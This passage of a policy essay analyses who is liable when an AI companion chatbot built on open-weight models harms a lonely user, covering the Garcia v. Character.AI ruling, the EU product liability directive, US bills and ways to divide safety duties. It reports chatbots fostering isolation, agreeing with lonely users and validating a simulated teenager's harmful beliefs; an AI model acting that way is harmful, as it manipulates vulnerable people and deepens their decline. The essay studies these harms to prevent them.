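The court also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that Character.AI was in a position to control. It wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, a holding that might have given the company a constitutional defence. Goldman disagreed with the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology had confused the judge.

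Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model began at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing services. The court found these allegations enough for a claim against Google as a component maker, even though Google didn't run the app. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

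The ruling also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI to do wrong, partly because Google had fitted its cloud services to the company's needs. Selling routine services doesn't normally count as the "substantial assistance" this claim requires, but tuning servers for one companion app, as DigitalOcean did for Character.AI, is less routine. Dan would still have to show that the host actually knew about the wrongdoing. Showing that it carelessly failed to notice wouldn't be enough.

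*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties settled. No jury decided whether the app was defective or what Google had contributed.

### Would an open-model developer be in Google's position?

*Garcia* concerned Character.AI's own models, so it only suggests how a court might treat the developer of an open-weight model. Developers can take some comfort from the court's statement that Google hadn't supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character.AI had used technology similar to what Google had made public.

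A developer could argue that, like a researcher who publishes a paper, it merely made technology public. That comparison seems weak, because published research helps others build something similar, whereas the company behind Wren runs the developer's actual weights, with the hobbyist's changes.

The second route to component liability looks much less promising for Dan. The developer never worked with the company, and the court cited an earlier case in which even designing car seats with the carmaker didn't count as substantial participation. So Dan would probably have to prove that the weights were defective at release. The developer would reply that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because somebody built a bad companion with it. Dan's case would be much stronger if the developer had found the fault in its own tests and published nothing about it.

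Dan would also struggle to win a case against the hobbyist. Strict liability in the US generally applies to people in the business of supplying a product, and somebody who gives a model away is not in that business. Dan would have to prove negligence, perhaps by showing that the hobbyist knew about the problem and hid it.

Prominent lawsuits filed in 2026 are about companies' own closed models, so they are unlikely to settle who is liable for harm caused by chatbots built on open-weight models. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI in October. In November, a couple's suit over Gemini on their daughter's school laptop reached federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

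A test case could still involve Character.AI, which now relies on open-weight models. Anyone harmed by a character running on one would have a reason to sue the model's developer too, especially now that Character.AI is bankrupt.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, settles some of the questions that *Garcia* left open. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Wren was released earlier, but software that its maker substantially modifies counts as newly supplied, so replacing the model in January could bring Wren under the new rules.

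The directive, whose text Lexaris reproduces, counts software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The eight-person company would therefore be liable for a defect in Wren even if it had been careful.

Dan would have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, according to a European Parliament summary. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage, so his depression would qualify, though loneliness alone would not. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that Dan has shown to be likely.

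The maker of integrated software is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, according to heise online's *Software providers beware*. Dan could claim the full amount from either, and they would divide the cost between themselves. A component maker has a defence if the fault came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. That defence would help a developer whose model behaved well until the company told Wren to be clingy.

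Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a hazard or makes one worse. That test depends on risk instead of computing power, so it could cover a fine-tune far below the European Commission's one-third threshold. But role-play training would be harder to call a substantial modification if the original developer's risk assessment had foreseen role-play.

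Someone who modifies a product isn't liable for defects in parts the changes didn't affect. This rule works well for a machine with a new motor, but fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model, so a fine-tuner could rarely point to a part that stayed the same.

### Are free weights exempt?

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a commercial product, the business, not the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for defects in the software. The hobbyist would probably qualify for this exemption. The eight-person company would then have to compensate Dan for the effects of the hobbyist's training and would have no claim against the hobbyist under the directive.

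Liability is less clear when a business gives away a model's weights under Apache 2.0 and also sells access to a hosted version. The free release attracts programmers, some of whom become paying customers.

The developer could argue that it charges nothing for the weights, collects no personal data from downloaders, and lets anyone modify the weights. Under the directive's preamble, putting software in an open repository also isn't in itself commercial supply. But the directive's definition of commercial supply includes products a business provides for free, and this release is part of how the developer makes money. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law with a similar exemption, treats an intention to earn money from related services as a sign of commercial activity.

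The case against the exemption seems stronger, but heise online notes that its scope is still under discussion.

| Who releases the weights | Is the release likely to be exempt? |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist who shares a role-play version for free | Yes |
| A university with no related business | Probably |
| A business promoting its paid service | Probably not |
| A business that takes personal data in return | Often not |
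| A business whose licence restricts uses | Doubtful, because the model may not be open source |

Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity, according to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. The row on personal data reflects this.

A developer outside the exemption could still argue that nobody could have discovered the fault when it released the model. The directive allows this defence unless a member state removes it. The defence gets weaker as researchers publish more studies of how models behave in long conversations.

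### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed shifting liability both toward AI developers and away from them. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue an AI system's developer under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Dan would have a clearer way to sue the model's developer, but the developer would presumably blame the role-play training and Wren's system prompt.

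The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft is about frontier AI, so it might not cover the model behind Wren. Dan also might not count as a third party, because he was using the chatbot himself.

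Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that published certain documentation from civil suits when professionals, such as doctors, used their AI with clients. A therapist who recommended a chatbot to a patient might then bear more of the risk. The bill would not affect Dan's claim, because no professional was involved.

The AI LEAD and RISE bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The AI LEAD Act would be the most useful of the three to Dan, but it could discourage open releases. A developer that earns nothing from downloads of its model might not want to risk a lawsuit over every product built with it. Limiting developers' liability to faults they could have found before release would reduce that problem.

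### Can a contract shift the cost?

Contracts can shift the cost of harm between businesses, but they seldom remove an injured person's claim. The developer's licence disclaims warranties to the company that downloads the model. The injured person never accepted that licence, so the disclaimer is much more likely to stop the company from recovering its losses from the developer than to stop the injured person from suing.

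The company would have similar trouble with its filter vendor if their contract caps damages at a year's fees. It may also have promised to cover its host's legal costs. It could therefore end up paying nearly everything, even if several parties contributed to the harm.

Wren might try to exclude liability to Dan himself through the terms of service. Under the EU directive, a contract can't limit or exclude an injured person's rights. American courts generally don't let sellers disclaim strict liability for injuries to consumers either, though they may enforce a clause that sends the dispute to private arbitration.

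The directive's one concession to small software companies is that the maker of a finished product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from a small supplier of defective software. If the eight-person company buys its filter from another small business, it should check the contract for such a waiver.

### When the defendant can't pay or can't be reached

People with valid claims can recover little from a company with no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Lawsuits were part of the reason, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

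*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for Character.ai's app, models and brand, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both deals still need court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. State regulators are pushing back, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

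Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer can run the app largely without the old company's debts. People with earlier injury claims would generally have to seek payment from insurance or whatever money the old company has left. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid from that money first. The early filings covered in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) didn't explain what would happen to the lawsuits.

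Component-maker liability can matter a lot to an injured person when the chatbot company can't pay. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes how Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. Character.AI remained a separate company with its own debts, but Garcia could also sue Google, which could afford to pay. If the company behind Wren went bankrupt, Dan would have a similar reason to sue the model's developer. Liability insurance would be another source of money for him, unless the policy excluded harm caused by AI.

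Suing the hobbyist instead is a poor option. A court could order the site that hosts the role-play model to hand over the hobbyist's account details, but the site might have only an email address, and the hobbyist might have no money to pay damages.

A developer abroad may be hard to sue or collect from, even if it has plenty of money. If Wren's model came from China, an American court would first have to decide whether it had authority over a company that had only put a file online. Even if Dan won, he might be unable to enforce the judgment in China. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the US to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to start a case but not necessarily to collect money.

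Under the EU directive, a person injured by a foreign manufacturer's product can claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can also be liable if it fails to identify one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. These rules suit a physical product better than a downloaded model, which may have no importer or representative. If everyone liable is insolvent, member states may, but don't have to, pay victims from a compensation scheme.

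## Principles for dividing the duty, tested on hard cases

A court hearing Dan's claim would decide who pays for harm that has already happened. Writers on law, economics and AI have proposed several principles for answering the separate question of who should have prevented it. These principles would all lead to the same answer about a host that leaves its data centre unlocked, but not about Wren.

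### Responsibility follows control

Drupal founder Dries Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controls. The model developer controls training, testing and release. The product builder controls what the system can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Buytaert compares this with drink-driving, where different rules apply to people who each have a different chance to prevent a crash. Carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers must stay under an alcohol limit, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving somebody who is visibly drunk.

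The best argument for this principle is that a duty does no good if the person who has it can't change anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* applies the same idea to liability. It treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the processors to the records of what the system did, and would make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it.

That works if each failure belongs to one layer, but several parties could have changed Wren's reply in the sixth week. Buytaert accepts that more than one party may be responsible for the same incident, but this doesn't settle how much each has to do.

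Parties can also give up control, as a developer does almost entirely when it publishes a model's weights. If that also ended its responsibility, publishing would be an easy way to escape it. Buytaert avoids this by treating the release as one of the choices a developer is responsible for. His own project, Drupal, also has a duty that continues after release. Its security team can't repair other people's websites, but it controls when it publishes a fix and a warning. An open-weight developer is in much the same position with chatbots that others build on its model.

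### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and his coauthor Douglas Melamed describe the efficient outcome as the one with the lowest sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. If one company could prevent a $5,000 injury by spending $100 and another would have to spend $1,000, the first should have to pay for the injury, because it will then spend the $100 to prevent it. According to *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* (Kennedy and Fisher, 2006), Calabresi's central theme was that the law should encourage sensible precautions rather than try to eliminate every accident.

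It is hard to identify the cheapest avoider. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked the answer. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions was cheapest.

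In the Wren case, they might even disagree about what counts as a cost. A limit on late-night sessions takes very little programming, but if lost subscriptions count, it looks expensive for the company precisely because the company profits from those sessions.

In such cases, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily correct the mistake by paying whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar arrangement, in which only the downstream firms bear safety costs and they can pay the model's provider for extra safety training. But that provider sells access to its model and negotiates a fee with each firm. Nobody negotiates a fee for a free download, and each company that uses the model would rather let the others pay for the improvement, so eight people could hardly organise such a deal.

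Calabresi and Melamed consider who ends up richer or poorer as well as efficiency, so a rule that was efficient overall could still be wrong if people like Dan bore the losses.

### Whoever has the information and the capability

The University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* assigns a task to whoever has the knowledge and ability to act constructively. This makes sense, because they would recognise the problem and know how to respond. The profile also covers organisations that have the opportunity to develop that ability. The eight-person company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that nobody on its staff understands loneliness, because it could pay a clinician to advise it.

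This principle works best when one party has both the information and the skill, which is rare in these supply chains. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that no single actor has a complete picture. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses a related problem that researchers call the "accountability horizon", where companies can see little of the chain beyond the businesses they have contracts with. The company behind Wren, for example, can see little of the role-play group.

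The principle could also give companies a reason to avoid learning about their users. If the company deleted its logs every night, it would know less about Dan and might claim to owe him less. The profile's wording about opportunity partly closes this loophole, because the company could have kept the logs.

### One owner or several

The Coalition for Secure AI wants one accountable party for every activity, so that nobody can assume somebody else is handling it. The case for overlapping duties comes from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that bears none of the loss may do too little to prevent it. If only the company pays for what happens to Dan, the developer has no financial reason to test whether its model encourages isolation.

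A party that holds the duty alone must be able to do the work or get somebody else to do it, and the company can't make the developer do anything. When duties overlap, each party may wait for the others to act. Overlap can also be wasteful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that safeguards at the model level prevent a model from generating prohibited content more reliably than overlapping safeguards in every product, but that some risks arise only once somebody has built a product.

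The two approaches can be combined by giving each task one owner and using several tasks, with different owners, to protect Dan from the same harm. The extra tasks still have to be worth the burden they add, and a duty on one party can change what the others do.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this with a developer, a builder that adapts the developer's technology, and a regulator. In the simplest version, the regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both businesses, which then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the technology to a safety level *a*, at a cost of *a*². The builder raises it to *b*, at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². The finished product earns revenue equal to its safety level, *b*.

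Suppose the builder and the developer split the revenue equally and there is no regulation. The builder gets half of any extra revenue, so it stops adding safety at 0.25, where any more would cost it more than its share of the revenue gained. The developer makes the same calculation and also contributes 0.25. The product's safety level is therefore 0.50, and each business makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

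Now the regulator requires the builder to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop investing in safety, because it knows the builder has to make up the difference. The builder spends 0.49² = 0.2401 and receives 0.245, so it keeps a profit of 0.0049. The developer receives 0.245 and spends nothing. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the businesses also renegotiate their split, and safety again ends at 0.49.

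The fall can be much larger than 0.01. By the same formulas, with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 removes about a quarter of the original safety. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't lower it. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the builder, safety doubles to 1 and each business's profit rises to 0.25. The two businesses couldn't reach this result by themselves, because once the developer had done its part, the builder would earn more by doing less than it had promised.

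Laufer and colleagues assume that the developer moves first and shares the revenue, that each further improvement in safety costs more than the last, and that the regulator enforces the minimum levels strictly. They also assume that the builder can make up for anything the developer leaves out, which is doubtful for a fault deep in a model's weights.

The assumption about revenue fits open weights worst. The company behind Wren pays the developer nothing. In the model, a developer with no share of the revenue wouldn't invest in safety even without regulation, so a weak rule for builders couldn't make it invest less. Backfiring is therefore a bigger worry for AI models that companies pay to use.

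A developer that gained nothing from releasing its weights for free would respond to any costly requirement by not releasing them. Real developers do gain something, so they would probably tolerate some duties. This is a good reason to start with cheap ones, such as testing long conversations and publishing the results.

### A thousand companion apps

An invented example shows how much the best division depends on whether builders comply. Suppose 1,000 apps use the same model, and each is expected to cause $100 of harm. Before release, the developer could spend $20,000 on a fix that removes 30% of the harm in every app. Each builder could also spend $30 to monitor its app's conversations, which would remove half of whatever harm remained.

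If every builder monitors and the developer does nothing, the builders prevent $50,000 of harm for $30,000, a net benefit of $20,000. If the developer also makes the fix, together they prevent $65,000 of harm for $50,000, and the net benefit falls to $15,000. The fix alone prevents $30,000 of harm for $20,000.

| Net benefit | All 1,000 builders monitor | Only 300 monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alone | $20,000 | $6,000 |
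| Fix and monitoring | $15,000 | $11,500 |
| Fix alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If every builder monitors, the fix isn't worth adding, because monitoring would already prevent much of the same harm. If only 300 do, combining the two is best. Monitoring alone becomes the better choice once two-thirds of builders (667 or more) do it.

A regulator should therefore estimate compliance before deciding whom to regulate. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests asking whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is enough to deter violations. It notes that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A thousand small companies, some with only one employee, are hard to inspect, so a compliance rate of 30% is plausible.

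The timing of the fix matters too. If the developer publishes it after release and only 300 builders install it, the fix costs $20,000 but prevents only $9,000 of harm, a net loss of $11,000.

The fix could also make builders less willing to monitor. Suppose a builder expects to pay for 80% of the harm its app causes. Without the fix, monitoring costs the builder $30 and saves it $40. With the fix, monitoring saves it only $28, so it stops. This is the reverse of the problem Laufer and colleagues found, because here the developer's effort leads the builder to do less. A rule requiring monitoring would prevent this if somebody enforced it.

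### Every message passes the filter

In Dan's case, the company controls Wren and has Dan's history, so two of the principles give it the duty to notice what is happening. It is less clear who could do this most cheaply, because a vendor could build a detector for slow withdrawal once and sell it to a thousand companies, which would cost much less than each company building its own.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested something similar for conversations about mental health. A small classifier flags possible risk in light of the earlier conversation, a second step checks what it flags, and the system then guides the chatbot's reply. Both models tested improved, the open-source one more than the other. But even the clinicians who labelled the conversations disagreed about when to flag a risk, and it is probably harder to say when Dan began to withdraw.

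Developers could also help. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) recommends that companions move from supportive replies to gently challenging the user when signs of risk appear, and suggests using simulated conversations to train companions to do this.

The detector and the training can't replace the conversation history. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well models judge suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score by 59.4 points, but models still did worse without the surrounding messages. Only the company has all six weeks of messages, so it should answer for whether anybody noticed the risk. The vendor should answer for its detector only as far as it promised the detector would work.

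### Training for warmth weakens crisis replies

Suppose a business fine-tunes a model to sound warmer and sells it to the company, and the new version suggests outside help to suicidal users less often than the original did. This fault is hypothetical, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested their warm models on factual and medical questions, not on replies to people in crisis. But it is plausible, since those models were least reliable when users sounded sad.

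Here all the principles give the fine-tuner the duty to find the fault. It made the change, has both versions of the model, and can run one test for all its customers. It may also have an easy way to prevent the fault. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on conversations in which sceptical, blunt users receive warm, calming replies did better on adversarial safety tests than models trained on ordinary empathetic conversations or on replies rewritten to sound warmer. Training for warmth may therefore reduce safety less if the fine-tuner chooses its examples well.

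*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists documentation, testing and safeguards as possible duties for downstream developers. It also warns that these developers may accidentally disable safety features or lack the access they need to protect a model adequately. Open weights reduce the access problem, and the risk of accidents is a reason to require testing.

The test has to examine what the model does for the user. In *DistressBench*, in 35.3% of the conversations where the model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it still left out a step that clinicians wanted, such as directing the user to a particular kind of help. A test that checked only for a phone number would also have passed a reply described in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), in which Grok 4.3 gave a simulated teenage girl two crisis lines but validated her harmful beliefs.

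The company still has its own duty, because its app can show a helpline whatever the model writes. It should be responsible for crisis referral in the app even when the fine-tuner caused the fault. The fine-tuner should answer to the company for selling an untested model.

### A hobbyist runs a public bot

Suppose a student puts a free companion bot on a chat platform, and 2,000 people start talking to it. She chose the model, wrote the character and can read the logs. She is the application builder, so her control and information both make her responsible, even though she earns nothing.

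Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) that giving AI away doesn't excuse carelessness. He traces the idea of special treatment for open-source AI to an old, now discredited theory that charities should be immune from lawsuits. His argument is persuasive, because a harmful conversation is just as bad for the user when the bot is free.

But making the student liable may not prevent much harm. Kennedy and Fisher mention an exception to the economic case for damages when defendants are "judgment proof", meaning they have too little money to pay. She could lose her savings and a victim would still receive very little. She also won't learn to recognise a user in trouble just because she could be sued.

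Her duties should therefore be limited to what she can do in an evening. She can switch on a ready-made guardrail, display a helpline, limit how long people talk to the bot, and turn it off if she learns that it is hurting somebody. She can't review 2,000 people's conversations, so she should either cap the number of users or remove the long-term memory that makes the bot a companion.

The chat platform should step in if she doesn't. It can see how popular the bot has become, require a few basic safeguards above a certain number of users, and remove the bot after a credible complaint. If rules covered only established companies, some users might move to less careful providers, a risk that *Mapping AI Policy* raises for markets that are easy to enter. A student who runs the bot from her own website is harder to deal with, because her host may not know what she is running until somebody complains.

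### A user runs the model alone

If Dan runs the role-play model on his own laptop, the principle of control gives the worst answer. He controls the model, the instructions and the memory, so he would seem to be responsible for his own decline. Buytaert sensibly makes users responsible only for deliberate misuse, which would cover a con artist who used the same model to write scripts for scam calls. Dan isn't misusing anything, and although he can close the laptop, he may not be able to see that he should.

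Dan also has less information than he seems to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that others found earlier in the chain. Dan knows he is lonely, but he doesn't know that the model tends to agree with lonely people, which the developer might know.

The developer's work before release matters more when people run the model alone, because no builder is monitoring it. Counting these users could change the result for the thousand apps. Suppose they will suffer a further $50,000 of harm. The fix removes 30% of that as well, which adds $15,000 to its benefit. Even if every builder complied, the fix and monitoring together would then be worth $30,000, compared with $20,000 for monitoring alone. About $16,700 of harm to lone users would be enough to justify adding the fix.

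Some harm would remain. Preventing all of it would mean watching what people write on their own computers, a far greater intrusion than most of us would accept. Calabresi's approach allows for such harm, because he didn't aim to prevent every accident.

### A duty table for the companion app

The table below assigns responsibility for each task to one party, even when someone else does the work. "The company" means the eight-person company behind Wren.

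| Task | Who acts | Who answers | Evidence they keep | Who steps in if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the original model in long conversations | Developer | Developer | Turn-by-turn results for the exact version | The company, by testing the model itself or choosing another |
| Check what role-play training changed | Role-play group | Role-play group | The same tests before and after, and a description of the training data | The company, by comparing the two versions |
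| Warn about faults found after release | Whoever published the faulty version | The same party | A dated notice naming the affected versions | The download site, by posting a warning |
| Screen single messages and replies | Guardrail vendor | The company | Settings, alerts and measured error rates | The company, with a second filter or by pausing Wren |
| Write Wren's instructions and decide what she remembers | The company | The company | Each version, its date and its test results | An outside auditor, then the regulator |
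| Notice a user withdrawing over weeks | The company's software and a trained reviewer | The company | Usage trends, and the reasons for each decision | An outside auditor, then the regulator |
| Help a user in trouble | A trained employee or a clinician on contract | The company | When the alert came and what staff did | A person the user has named, or a crisis service |
| Install fixes and test Wren again | The company, or the host if it supplies the model | The company | Version history and repeated tests | The host, by refusing to run a version it knows is dangerous |
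| Take Wren offline | A named employee | The company | The decision and the reasons for it | The host, on the order of a court or regulator |

The company is responsible for six of the nine tasks, which is a lot for eight people. Outside help would reduce the work, but the company would still be responsible for all six.

The developer and the role-play group have promised the company nothing, so the last column matters most in their rows. The company should assume that either of them may do nothing, and decide in advance how it would respond. The evidence column also matters because, if the group publishes its test results, the company can check the group's work without having a contract with its members or knowing who they are.

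The row for Wren's instructions and memory is there partly to protect the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the person who approves the last step may face liability while the designer of the memory that caused the error does not. An employee who misses one worrying conversation shouldn't take all the blame for a character someone else designed to keep Dan talking.

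The weakest entry is the fallback for noticing a slow withdrawal. Few current chatbot laws would give a regulator reason to examine an adult's six weeks with Wren, and an outside auditor will come only if the company invites one, so for now probably nobody will check if the company doesn't.

The fallback for helping a user is easier to arrange. When Dan signs up, the company can ask whether he wants to name someone it can contact if it becomes worried about him. In the first week, he might well have named his sister.
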